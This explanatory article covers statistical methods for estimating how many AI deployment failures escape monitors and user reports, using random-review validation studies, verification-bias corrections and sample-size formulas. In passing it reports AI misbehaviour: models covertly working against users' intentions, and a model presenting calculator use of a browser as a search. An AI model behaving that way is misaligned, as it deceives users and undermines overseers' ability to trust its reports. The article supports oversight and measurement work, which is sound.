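# Estimating how many AI deployment failures go unreported: validation studies based on random review

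## What deployment failure reports count and what they leave out

Companies that run AI systems for the public learn of failures mainly from automated monitors that scan conversations and from complaints by users or employees. Staff check these alerts and complaints, and the confirmed cases become the official count. Both channels miss failures, so the official count is too low, and the size of the shortfall can't be worked out from the count alone. In a validation substudy, reviewers closely read a random sample of the interactions that the channels covered to estimate the share of failures the channels caught. Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease notifications, and some of the mathematics below comes from their work.

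Suppose an AI assistant handles 10 million interactions in three months and staff confirm 200 flagged failures, a reported rate of 2 in 100,000. We would expect 200 confirmed reports if the assistant fails once in 50,000 interactions and the reporting channels catch every failure, but also if it fails once in 5,000 and the channels catch 10%. In the second case, 1,800 of the 2,000 failures go unrecorded.

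### One count, many failure rates

The true failure rate, θ, is the share of all interactions that contain a failure, whether or not anyone noticed. The detection probability, s, also called sensitivity or recall, is the chance that a failure draws a flag and staff then confirm it. The reported rate, ρ, is the number of confirmed flagged failures, y, divided by the number of interactions, N, and it estimates θs. The missed rate, μ = θ(1 − s), is the share of all interactions that contain a failure left out of y, either because it drew no flag or because someone wrongly dismissed the flag.

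| | Every failure detected | Half detected | One in ten detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability s | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| True failure rate θ, per 100,000 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Failures in 10 million interactions | 200 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Expected confirmed reports | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Missed failures | 0 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Missed rate μ, per 100,000 | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Collecting more reports does not separate θ from s. If failures are rare and independent, y very nearly follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of rare events) with mean Nθs, so we can estimate only the product of the two unknowns, ρ. With 200 reports, a 95% interval for ρ runs from about 1.7 to 2.3 per 100,000. With a hundred times the traffic and 20,000 reports, the interval would shrink to between 1.97 and 2.03, but every column of the table would still fit as well as before.

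Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2019), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, encountered this problem with tuberculosis notifications in Brazil. In their model, all pairs of true rate and reporting probability with the same product have the same likelihood, meaning they explain the data equally well. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, point out that the counts alone can never rule out a reporting probability of 1, which would mean the record is complete.

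Separating the failure rate from the reporting rate takes stronger information than a variable that affects reporting but not failures. Brennan and colleagues simulated data in which one variable drove the event rate and an independent one drove reporting. With 50 data points, they could not even tell whether reporting rose or fell with its variable. Stoner and colleagues say that either some observations with complete reporting or a trustworthy prior estimate of the average reporting rate would be enough. A validation substudy is meant to create observations of the first kind by searching a small part of the data thoroughly enough to find all, or almost all, of the failures in it.

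Changes in the number of confirmed reports can mislead as much as the number itself. If a new monitor raises the share of failures that get reported, s, from 10% to 20% while the failure rate θ stays the same, confirmed reports double from 200 to 400, and the system seems to be getting worse on the company's charts.

### What counts as one failure

The unit throughout is the interaction, which is either one conversation or one run of an agent. An agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files. A conversation with three bad answers counts once. The choice of unit can change a rate severalfold. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied how 372 developers at Google used an internal coding assistant. They found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, a rate of 0.6% by turn and 2% by conversation.

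The written definition of a failure matters even more. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) included answers that missed the user's purpose and conversations that the user abruptly abandoned as failures, and found failures in 63% of the ChatGPT conversations they examined. The EU's AI Act has a much narrower definition. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a "serious incident" must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

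These definitions differ in breadth and in whether they count what a system did or the harm that followed. A reviewer can judge the system's conduct from a transcript, but the transcript usually does not show whether the user later came to harm. A validation substudy therefore has to define failures by conduct, and its θ will not be the rate of serious incidents as the Act defines them.

### From occurrence to confirmed report

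A failure is counted only if the company logs the interaction, a person or automated system notices the failure, the failure is flagged, the flag passes triage, and a reviewer confirms it. The detection probability is the product of the probabilities of passing each step, given that the failure passed the earlier ones. Most failures can therefore go uncounted even if each step keeps most of those that reach it. For example, if each of the five steps keeps 63%, about 10% of failures are counted.

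A random review can find failures only in its sampling frame, the list of logged interactions from which reviewers can draw, and this list can leave out some of a system's traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. It used only traffic from users who let the company use their data for model improvement, and excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. A complaint might still reveal a failure in the excluded traffic, but a random review of the remaining logs would not find it.

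Users then have to notice the failure before they can report it. Potts and Sudhof had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, label 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Of the 62,557 conversations with a failure, 79% contained no overt sign from the user of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. These figures call for caution because the labels come from AI models, both researchers work at a company in the field, and 63% of the conversations had only one user message, which left no later message in which to object. Among longer conversations, the share with no overt sign was 50%, so a complaint channel would still miss many failures before users decide whether to complain.

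Most users who notice a failure will not press a rating button. In the Google data, about 7% of turns carried negative sentiment, but only 0.6% got a rating, positive or negative. A developer's annoyance does not prove a failure, but the gap suggests that the rating buttons captured little of the dissatisfaction. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searches posts on X for cases of AI systems covertly working against their users' intentions, lists further reasons why failures go unreported: less technical users may not recognise what they have seen, and professional developers may be unable to share transcripts because of confidentiality. It concludes that it is impossible to determine how far the true rate exceeds the public one without developers' internal monitoring data.

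Automated monitors do not depend on anyone's motivation to report, but they detect only the kinds of failure they were set up to detect. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 36 verifiable public incidents and found that 19 had triggered no alert and surfaced weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or manual review. The set is small and hand-picked. It also necessarily excludes incidents that nobody discovered, so it cannot be used to estimate s.

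During triage, staff sort flags by urgency, merge duplicates and close what looks like noise. If they close a real failure by mistake, it is lost just as if nobody had flagged it. Failures can also be missed during confirmation, because some look fine on inspection. Bajaj gives the example of the New York attorney who in 2023 filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. They looked like any other citations, and only a check against the case law would have exposed them.

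Public registries narrow the count further because they include only failures that someone chose to publish. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) acknowledges that its largest block of records comes from one independent research site and that vendors with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in it. It also states that it does not estimate incidence or prevalence.

### Why review a sample of the same deployment

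The reported rate, ρ, gives one equation with two unknowns, θ and s. Random review of unflagged interactions provides a second equation by directly estimating μ, the rate of missed failures. Since every failure is either counted or missed, θ = ρ + μ and s = ρ/(ρ + μ). In the running example, μ is zero if detection is perfect and 18 per 100,000 if it is 10%, a difference reviewers can in principle detect. Studying the 200 confirmed cases, or the flags that led to them, more closely would reveal a good deal about false alarms but would not help estimate μ.

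A company that borrows s from another system instead of doing the review can get a badly wrong estimate. If the borrowed value is 50% and the true one is 10%, the company divides 2 by 0.5 and gets 4 failures per 100,000, when the correct figure is 20. The value of s is likely to differ between deployments because each step on the route above depends on local conditions: who the users are, how long conversations run, where the alert threshold is set, and how many people work through the queue. Detection varies even in tuberculosis reporting in Brazil, which is a far more settled system than any AI monitoring programme. The World Health Organization's estimates of detection there, cited by Stoner and colleagues, were 91%, 84% and 87% in three successive years, with further differences between municipalities according to their resources.

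Stoner and colleagues relied on a prior estimate of the reporting rate because complete local counts did not exist. That is defensible when nobody can do the review, provided the analyst shows how the result changes with the assumed rate. A developer with its own logs usually can do the review.

### Who relies on the counts

A developer can use deployment failure reports to revise an estimate made before release. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues took conversations from an earlier model, had a candidate model write the next reply, and used AI graders to forecast how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur. After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic. Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the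 model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000, and the measured rate was 35.2.

Such a comparison tests only the forecast of what the graders detect. A grader that recognises half of all cases would halve both the forecast and the observed count, so the forecast would look just as accurate. The problem is worse when routine flags replace graders. Suppose the company in the running example forecast 20 failures per 100,000 and the flags then caught 2. If the flags detected only 10% of failures, the forecast was correct, and the company would be wrong to lower it to 2.

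Regulators read incident reports, but as of October 2026 the law requires few of them. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Its chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, and this summer's amendments did not delay it, as the National Law Review notes. Article 73 creates a similar duty for high-risk systems. But the rules that make a system high-risk now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, so the duty seems to cover no systems before those dates. Before the amendments became law, Pinsent Masons also listed incident reporting among the high-risk rules facing delay.

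In the United States, California's SB 53 requires only a handful of frontier developers to report incidents, and only those involving catastrophic harm, security breaches or loss of control. New York's RAISE Act, which is similarly narrow, takes effect in 2027. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe both laws in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* and report finding no other jurisdiction with an AI-specific reporting duty as of May 2026.

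Raw incident counts depend on how likely failures are to be reported, how much a system is used, and how often each use causes harm. If one company files 5 reports and another files 50, the second may have a worse system, more customers or better monitoring. A regulator who assumes that the company with more reports has the worse system gives companies a reason not to look for failures.

### Finding a missed failure, estimating s, estimating θ

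People who propose to "check what the monitors miss" may have any of three goals, and a study that serves one can be nearly useless for another.

Finding even one missed failure proves that s is below 100%, and it may expose a kind of failure that nobody had thought to monitor. Random sampling is a slow way to find one. With μ at 18 per 100,000, reviewers would read about 5,600 unflagged interactions for each missed failure. For rarer failures, random sampling hardly works. In OpenAI's example, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Reviewers can find missed failures faster by searching where they expect them, and a failure found that way still proves that s is below 100%. But a targeted search can't show how common missed failures are, however many it finds.

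Estimating s, which describes the reporting channels, requires both caught and missed failures from the same population, in proportions that selection has not distorted. A random review could in principle estimate θ without any flags, because θ describes the system rather than the channels.

When ρ is well known, s and θ determine each other, which is probably why people treat them as the same goal, but they make different demands on a study. Suppose a review of the running example establishes only that μ is below 3 per 100,000. Then θ is between 2 and 5 per 100,000, which is enough for a regulator whose limit is 10 per 100,000. But the detection probability s could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, so an engineer who wanted to know whether the monitor catches nine failures in ten has learned almost nothing.

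## How a reviewed random sample reveals the missed failures

A validation substudy has two phases. First, the routine channels quickly sort every interaction into flagged or unflagged, with some mistakes. Reviewers then classify a small random sample of the same interactions slowly and accurately. Statisticians call this a two-phase design, or double sampling.

### A cheap check on everything and a careful check on a few

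Double sampling theory was the statistician Jerzy Neyman's last contribution to survey sampling, according to *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations*. In a 1938 paper, he considered surveys in which the quantity of interest is expensive to measure but a related variable is cheap. Researchers record the cheap variable for a large first sample and use it to sort people into groups. They then measure the quantity of interest in a smaller second sample drawn from those groups.

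In 1970 Aaron Tenenbein adapted the design to yes-or-no classifications that can be wrong. A cheap, fallible classifier sorts a large number of units, and an expensive, error-free one also sorts a random subsample. As Evans, Guttman and colleagues explain in *Bayesian Analysis of Binary Data Subject to Misclassification*, the units sorted by both form a two-by-two table that lets an analyst estimate how often the cheap classifier errs.

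Monitoring an AI system resembles a problem in Norway's labour statistics. *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements* (Swensen, 1988) uses administrative registers that recorded whether each person belonged to the labour force, with errors from late updates and mismatched definitions. Quarterly interviews gave the right answer for a sample of the same people. Monitors and user reports correspond to the registers, and the intensive review corresponds to the interviews. Tenenbein assumed that the expensive classifier makes no mistakes, and the formulas below assume the same of reviewers, although real reviewers do make mistakes.

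### Which interactions to review

Suppose the 200 confirmed failures in the running example came from 1,000 flags, and the other 800 were false alarms. The company has to decide which interactions its reviewers will read.

If staff read only the flags, they would find that 200 of the 1,000 were right, a precision of 20%. That helps with setting an alert threshold or staffing the queue, but precision doesn't measure s. The precision estimate can also be wrong if staff check only some of the flags and pick them for other reasons, such as how angrily the user complained. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes the same problem in medicine. The share of positive results that are right stays unbiased if only the test result decides who gets the definitive examination, but not if other information about the patient also affects that decision.

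The reviewers could instead draw a random sample from all traffic, regardless of flags. This gives an unbiased estimate of θ even if the flag records are unreliable, but it estimates s poorly because the sample contains so few failures, flagged or unflagged. If failures occur 10 times in 100,000 interactions and the channels catch 20% of them, a sample of 100,000 will contain about ten failures, two of them flagged. The 95% interval for s would then be roughly 6% to 51%.

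In *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024) make the same point about software that searches health records for patients with a given disease. If 2% of patients have the disease, a random sample of 500 contains about ten of them. Even if the software found nine of the ten, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 60% to nearly 100%.

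It is better to confirm every flag and use the remaining effort to review a random sample of the unflagged interactions. This gives 200 caught failures instead of two, and the sample is needed only to estimate the missed ones. With 100,000 unflagged interactions in the sample, the interval for s shrinks to about 11% to 34%. A sample drawn from all traffic and used alone would need about 480,000 interactions to do as well. Confirming every flag adds 1,000 reviews, most of which staff have to do anyway.

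Triage staff may have dismissed some flags as noise that were real failures. Reviewers should reread the dismissed flags, or add them to the pool they sample from, and count any failure they find there as missed. In the example, they reread all 800 and agree that none was a failure.

### Verification bias

Reviewers have now read all of the flagged interactions but only 1% of the others. Suppose the channels caught 200 failures and reviewers find eight more in the sample. Each of the eight represents about 100 failures in the unflagged traffic, so the channels missed about 800 and their estimated detection probability is 20%. Dividing 200 by the 208 known failures would give 96%, which is too high because it leaves out the failures in the traffic that nobody read.

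Epidemiologists call this error verification bias. It occurs when an analyst computes sensitivity only from checked cases, and the test result influenced which cases were checked. If reviewers read only flagged cases, every failure they know of was flagged, so s comes out at 100% whatever its true value. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain the correction with a hypothetical cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Seventy-five of these agree to a biopsy, which confirms cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, and five have cancer. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients to everyone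 with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans is about 67 cancers, and one-eighth of the 400 with normal scans is 50. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

The correction works only if, within each group, the patients who had a biopsy resemble those who did not. This is doubtful when patients and doctors decide who gets one, because someone who has a biopsy despite a normal scan may well have had symptoms. A company would have the same problem if it relied on unflagged conversations that happened to reach a reviewer, for instance because a journalist asked about them. If reviewers draw the unflagged conversations at random, the ones they review will, on average, resemble the rest.

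Both groups should also get the same quality of review. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones will inflate sensitivity. In a study of lung scans that it cites, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results got the definitive X-ray of the blood vessels. The researchers judged the other 74 by a different standard. Reviewers of an AI system could easily repeat this mistake by reading flagged agent runs with the full tool logs open and skimming the transcripts of the rest.

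Researchers who correct the estimate sometimes still overstate its precision. Bhasin and colleagues give an example in which the software marks 100 patients as having a disease and 1,000 as not having it, and reviewers read 50 charts from each group. They confirm 49 of the marked patients and find three missed cases among the unmarked. Correction lowers the estimated sensitivity from 94% to 62%. The paper gives a 95% interval of 55% to 68% for the corrected figure, which is implausibly narrow because the figure depends on only three missed cases in 50 charts. Allowing for sampling error in that count would widen the interval to about 35% to 83%.

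### From eight missed failures to an estimate

In the running example, the reviewers confirm all the flags, draw m = 100,000 of the unflagged interactions and find x = 8 failures.

| | Interactions | Reviewed | Failures found | Estimated failures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Unflagged | 9,999,000 | 100,000 | 8 | 800 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 101,000 | 208 | 1,000 |

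The last column follows the estimator that Swensen used for the Norwegian data. We take the failure rate among the reviewed interactions in each group, multiply it by the group's share of all traffic, and add the two products. The flagged group contributes y/N, since reviewers read all of it. The unflagged group contributes x/m times its share of traffic, which here is 0.9999. When flags are this rare we can leave the share out, so that

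θ̂ ≈ y/N + x/m

and, since s = ρ/(ρ + μ),

ŝ = (y/N) / (y/N + x/m).

The hats mark estimates. If y/N is 2 per 100,000 and x/m is 8 per 100,000, then θ̂ is 10 per 100,000, or one failure in 10,000 interactions, and ŝ is 2/10, or 20%.

Eight is a small number, and another random draw might easily have produced five or twelve. To put an interval around ŝ, it helps to work with the odds of detection, s/(1 − s), which is the ratio of caught to missed failures. The estimated odds are (y/N)/(x/m), and their logarithm is

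log(y/N) − log(x/m).

The company knows N and m exactly, so all the uncertainty comes from the counts y and x. Both count rare events, so they very nearly follow Poisson distributions. The logarithm of a Poisson count has a variance of about one divided by the count, and the variances of the two logarithms add because the counts come from separate groups. The standard error of the log odds is therefore about √(1/y + 1/x).

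In the example, this standard error is √(1/200 + 1/8), or 0.36. The odds of detection are 0.25, and their logarithm is −1.39. Moving 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −2.09 and −0.68, or odds of 0.12 and 0.51. Converting these odds to probabilities gives a 95% interval for s of 0.11 to 0.34. Dividing the 200 reports by these two values gives a range of about 600 to 1,800 failures in the three months.

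An engineer can conclude from this result that the channels miss most failures, probably at least two out of three. But a regulator whose limit is 10 failures per 100,000 can't tell whether the system meets it, because the interval for θ runs from about 6 to 18 per 100,000.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from x. The eight missed failures contribute 0.125 of the 0.130 variance, and the 200 reports contribute the other 0.005. If the company had a hundred times the traffic and 20,000 reports but still reviewed 100,000 unflagged interactions and found eight failures, the interval would be barely narrower, running from 0.11 to 0.33.

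The formula is an approximation, but it is reasonably accurate here. For a count of eight, an exact Poisson interval is 3.5 to 15.8, which gives a detection probability between 11% and 37%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) examines the choice between approximate and exact intervals for document searches, where recall is the share of relevant documents that a search retrieves. Exact intervals can be unavailable or too complex to compute, and they are often wider than necessary, so they cover the true value more often than their stated confidence level.

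The estimate becomes erratic when reviewers find few missed failures. Suppose they had read 12,500 unflagged interactions instead of 100,000. They would have expected to find one failure, which would again have given an estimate of 20%. Finding two would have given 11%, and finding none would have given 100%. The interval formula also cannot be used when x is zero, because it divides by x. Webber warns that small samples may contain no relevant documents from the unretrieved part and so give a misleading impression of perfect recall.

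Cronin and Vickers found a published case of this. A 2004 study of self-collected swabs for detecting cervical cancer reported a sensitivity of 100% after correcting for verification bias. Only 122 of its 435 participants had the definitive examination, which found no missed cancers. One missed cancer would have cut the corrected sensitivity to 70%.

They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the definitive test, mostly those with high scores on the screening test. Over 2,000 repetitions, the average estimate of the screening test's accuracy was close to the truth, but individual estimates varied widely and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which summarises how well a test separates sick from healthy patients, so the 77% does not apply directly to the interval for s. It is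 still a good reason to distrust any interval that depends on one or two missed cases.

### How much the flags reduce the work

Since the company has already paid for its monitors, we might hope that their flags would make the review much smaller. Tenenbein's formula for the variance of the estimated rate shows how much they help. In the notation used here, with m interactions drawn at random for review from all N, it is

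Var(θ̂) ≈ θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − K)/m + K/N].

K is the squared correlation between the flag and the truth, each coded as 0 or 1. In *Three Phase Sampling for Misclassified Binary Data*, Erdem (1984) calls it the reliability coefficient and describes its extremes. When K is 0, the flag is useless and the estimate is only as precise as one from the review alone. When K is 1, the flag is as good as an accurate review, and the estimate is as precise as if all N interactions had been accurately reviewed.

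Because N is usually far larger than m, the second term has little effect, and the flags reduce the amount of review required to about 1 − K of what it would be without them. In labour statistics this reduction can be large. Swensen constructed three examples in which K was 0.40, 0.51 and 0.77. When each round of interviews used a fresh sample, adding the register cut the variance of an estimated change to 60%, 49% and 23% of its value with interviews alone.

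Rare failures are less favourable. Erdem gives K in terms of the classifier's error rates. If e is the chance that a sound interaction gets a flag and P is the share of all interactions that get one, his expression becomes

K = θ(1 − θ)(s − e)² / [P(1 − P)].

Suppose there are no false flags, either because the monitors raise none or because staff have removed them. Then e is 0, and the flagged share P is simply θs. Substituting these gives

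K = θ(1 − θ)s² / [θs(1 − θs)] = s(1 − θ)/(1 − θs).

When θ is tiny, both brackets are very close to 1, so K ≈ s. For example, with one failure in 10,000 and a detection probability of 20%, K is 0.19998.

So the flags reduce the required review only to a fraction 1 − s of its original size. If estimating θ would take 100,000 random reviews without flags, it takes 80,000 when the channels catch 20% of failures, 50,000 when they catch half, and 10,000 when they catch 90%. The reduction is smallest for companies whose channels catch the smallest share of failures, and those companies need the review most.

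The same result follows from the estimator itself. The variance of y/N is ρ/N and the variance of x/m is μ/m. Their sum is θ[s/N + (1 − s)/m], which is Tenenbein's formula with K = s and θ small. The caught failures add almost nothing to the uncertainty because the company has counted them across all its traffic, but the missed failures are as hard to find as they would be without monitors.

False flags lower K further. When both failures and flags are rare, K is roughly s times the precision of the flags. In the running example the precision is 20%, so unconfirmed flags have a K of only 0.04 and would reduce the reviews needed from 100,000 to 96,000. Reviewing all 1,000 flags to remove the false ones raises K to 0.20 and reduces the number to 80,000, so those 1,000 reviews save about 16,000 reviews of random interactions.

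A monitor with a low error rate can be nearly useless for this purpose when failures are rare. Erdem considers a classifier that misses 10% of units with a trait and wrongly flags 10% of units without it. When 10% of units have the trait, K is 0.39. If we apply the same classifier to failures that occur once in 10,000 interactions, K falls to 0.0007. In 10 million interactions, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 failures, along with about a million interactions without a failure.

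### Other ways to spend the reviewing effort

A company with a million flags can't confirm them all, but it can review flagged interactions at a higher rate than unflagged ones. Tenenbein's subsample gives every interaction the same chance of review, which wastes effort when the two groups differ so much. Under Neyman's rule for dividing a sample between groups, an interaction's chance of review is proportional to the standard deviation within its group.

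In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.4 among flagged interactions, where one in five is a failure, and about 0.009 among unflagged ones. A flagged interaction should therefore be about 45 times as likely to be reviewed as an unflagged one. If unflagged interactions are sampled at 1%, this means reviewing about 450 of the 1,000 flags. Reviewing all 1,000 is more than is needed to estimate θ, but it adds only 550 reviews, and the company presumably wants to know about those failures anyway. The unflagged interactions can also be split further, for instance by risk score, and sampled at different rates.

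Erdem's own proposal adds a middle stage. A cheap classifier sorts everything, a better one sorts a subsample, and the accurate one sorts a subsample of that. In a deployment, an AI grader could be the middle stage between the monitors and the human reviewers. Whether the extra stage helps depends on the relative costs of the classifiers. In one of Erdem's examples, the middle classifier cost 10 times as much as the cheapest and the accurate one 50 times as much, and the extra stage lowered the variance by 12% for the same budget. In another, the accurate classifier cost only 2.5 times as much as the cheapest, and the extra stage raised the variance by 21%. The trait was present in 10% to 25% of units in these examples, so the figures do not transfer to rare failures.

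Reclassification sampling doesn't need an accurate reviewer. The analyst runs the imperfect classifier a second time on some or all of the units and infers its error rate from how often the two results differ. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) compared this method with ordinary designs on the same budget. For a condition that affects 10% of people and a test that is right 95% of the time, with an accurate test costing 100 times as much, the standard error of the ordinary design was 3.4 times that of reclassification sampling.

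The method is unreliable when failures are rare. In one simulation by Bekmetjev and colleagues, the true prevalence was 0.1% but the average estimate was 3.0%. The method also requires the analyst to know the ratio between the classifier's specificity (the share of sound cases that it passes) and its sensitivity. Bekmetjev and colleagues mostly assume that the two are equal, and their estimates are reasonably robust when the two differ by up to 5%. In the running example, however, the specificity is above 99.9% and the sensitivity is 20%. An analyst could enter the correct ratio, but because the specificity is almost 1, anyone who knew the ratio would already know the sensitivity, s.

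The assumption that causes the most trouble for AI monitoring is that errors are independent, so that a case the classifier missed once is as likely as any other to be missed again. If a monitor's errors were independent, a second run would flag only about 40 of the 200 known failures again, and the analyst would correctly infer that s is 20%. But a monitor that applies fixed rules will flag all 200 again and miss the same 800. Because the two runs agree perfectly, the analyst will wrongly conclude that the monitor catches every failure.

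## How large the review must be

In the running example, 100,000 reviews found eight missed failures and placed the detection probability between 11% and 34%. A company has to choose the number of reviews, m, before it sees the results. The right number depends on how rare missed failures are and on whether the company wants to estimate a rate or show that its channels are good enough.

### Precision and the number of missed failures found

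The variance of θ̂ derived above is θ[s/N + (1 − s)/m]. Let c be the relative standard error, meaning the standard error of θ̂ divided by θ. Then

c² = [s/N + (1 − s)/m] / θ.

N is usually so much larger than m that the first term hardly matters. Dropping it and solving for m gives

m ≈ (1 − s)/(c²θ).

At c = 0.25, a 95% interval extends about half the estimate's value in either direction. If the channels catch 20% of failures, the company needs 128,000 reviews to reach that precision when one interaction in 10,000 fails, and 128 million when one in 10 million fails. At five minutes each, 128,000 reviews would take one person about six years.

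| True failure rate θ | Reviews needed if s = 20% | Reviews needed if s = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 12,800 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 128,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.28 million | 800,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 128 million | 80 million |
| Missed failures the reviewers can expect to find, at any θ | 10 | 4 |

The amount of traffic, N, does not appear in the formula. Reviewing 128,000 interactions covers 12.8% of the traffic at a company with a million interactions and about 0.01% at one with a billion, but gives both nearly the same precision. Both can expect to find about ten missed failures. The expected number, mμ, equals (1 − s)²/c² whatever the failure rate.

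The formula is a poor guide when detection is good. If s is 90% and the failure rate is one in 10,000, it gives a sample of only 16,000 reviews, which would probably find no missed failures. The company would then estimate θ as its reported rate of 9 per 100,000. That estimate would be only 10% too low, but the company couldn't tell that the error was so small. Even if the missed rate were 18 per 100,000, twice the reported rate, 16,000 reviews would find no missed failures about 6% of the time.

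An engineer who wants to estimate the share of failures that the channels miss, 1 − s, to within the same 25% needs to find about 13 missed failures. This takes more reviews as s rises, because missed failures become rarer. With s at 90%, they occur once in 100,000 interactions, so the engineer needs about 1.3 million reviews.

Stamey, Young and Cecchini (2003), in *A Double-Sampling Approach for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for a Poisson Rate Parameter*, derived the same variance for combining a quick search that misses some items with a thorough search that misses none. Their data are counts of gallinule nests along a waterway in Louisiana. A quick search of 4,300 feet found 21 nests, and a thorough search of another 500 feet, by airboat, found 11. According to the paper, a quick search of those 500 feet had found seven of the 11, but the paper's estimates follow only if the quick search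 had missed seven, which puts s at 27%. Combining both searches gives 19.2 nests per 1,000 feet with a standard error of 5.4, compared with 22 and a standard error of 6.6 for the thorough search alone. Adding the quick search reduced the standard error by only 19% because it found so few of the nests.

Stamey and colleagues also worked out how to divide a budget between the two searches. Suppose thorough searching costs $75 per 1,000 feet, quick searching costs $8, and the budget is $750. If the quick search finds 34% of nests, the best plan is to search about 9,000 feet thoroughly and 9,700 feet quickly. If it finds 85%, the best plan is to search about 6,100 feet thoroughly and 36,200 feet quickly. Most AI companies run their monitors on all traffic, so they face this choice only when they consider an additional monitor. If that monitor would catch few failures, they will usually learn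 more about θ by spending the money on reviewers.

All these plans depend on s and θ, which nobody knows in advance. Stamey and colleagues suggest using a prior guess or a small pilot study. Alternatively, reviewers can read random unflagged interactions until they have found a fixed number of missed failures, say ten. Because the last interaction they read is always a failure, x/m would slightly overestimate the missed rate, and the unbiased estimate is (x − 1)/(m − 1). But nobody can say beforehand how long this kind of review will take.

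### When the review finds nothing

Suppose the reviewers had read 100,000 unflagged interactions and found no failures. The missed rate, μ, could still be above zero. The chance of finding no failures in m randomly drawn interactions is (1 − μ)^m, or about e^(−mμ), which falls to 5% when mμ reaches 3. So with 95% confidence μ is below 3/m, or 3 in 100,000 here. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

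*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives exact sample sizes for the same problem in document search, where a filter selects documents for people to read and nobody sees the rest. To show that fewer than 1% of the unselected documents are relevant, reviewers must read 299 of them without finding a relevant one. To show that fewer than 0.5% are, they must read 598. The rule of three gives 300 and 600.

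The bound on μ gives a bound on the detection probability:

s ≥ ρ/(ρ + 3/m).

In the running example ρ is 2 per 100,000 and 3/m is 3 per 100,000, so s is at least 40%. To show that s is at least some target s₀, we set the right-hand side equal to s₀ and solve for m. Dividing by N then gives the share of traffic that reviewers must read without finding a missed failure:

m/N ≈ 3s₀/[(1 − s₀)y].

With 200 confirmed failures among 10 million interactions, the company must review 1.5% of the interactions (150,000) for a target of 50% and 13.5% (1.35 million) for a target of 90%. With only three confirmed failures, even the 50% target requires reviewing all the traffic. Waiting for more reports reduces the share to review but not the number of reviews. After four such quarters, the company would have about 800 reports from 40 million interactions, and the 50% target would require reviewing 0.375%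 of the interactions, which is still 150,000.

The formula relies on two approximations, and which of them matters depends on what the company wants to show.

A team may want to show what share of this quarter's failures the channels caught. In that case y is an exact count. The rule of three assumes an infinite log, but in a finite one, each interaction that reviewers read leaves fewer that could contain a missed failure. If M failures were missed, the chance that the review finds none of them is about (1 − m/N)^M, which is smaller than e^(−Mm/N). Accounting for this, known as a finite population correction, reduces the number of interactions that need review. With 200 caught failures, a 90% target means ruling out 23 or more missed ones, which requires reviewing 12.2% of the traffic instead of 13.5%.

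The company may instead want to show how likely its channels are to catch a failure in general, including next quarter. Then y is also random, and the finite population correction does not apply. The company learns of a failure from either a confirmed report or the review. The chance that a given known failure came from a report is Nρ/(Nρ + mμ), and the chance that all y known failures did is this fraction to the power y. Setting that chance to 5% replaces 3/y in the formula with 0.05^(−1/y) − 1, which is always larger.

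| Confirmed failures y | Target s₀ | Rule of three | To show the share caught this quarter | To show the detection probability in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 90% | 13.5% | 12.2% | 13.6% |
| 20 | 50% | 15% | 13% | 16% |
| 20 | 90% | over 100% | 63% | impossible |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 53% | impossible |

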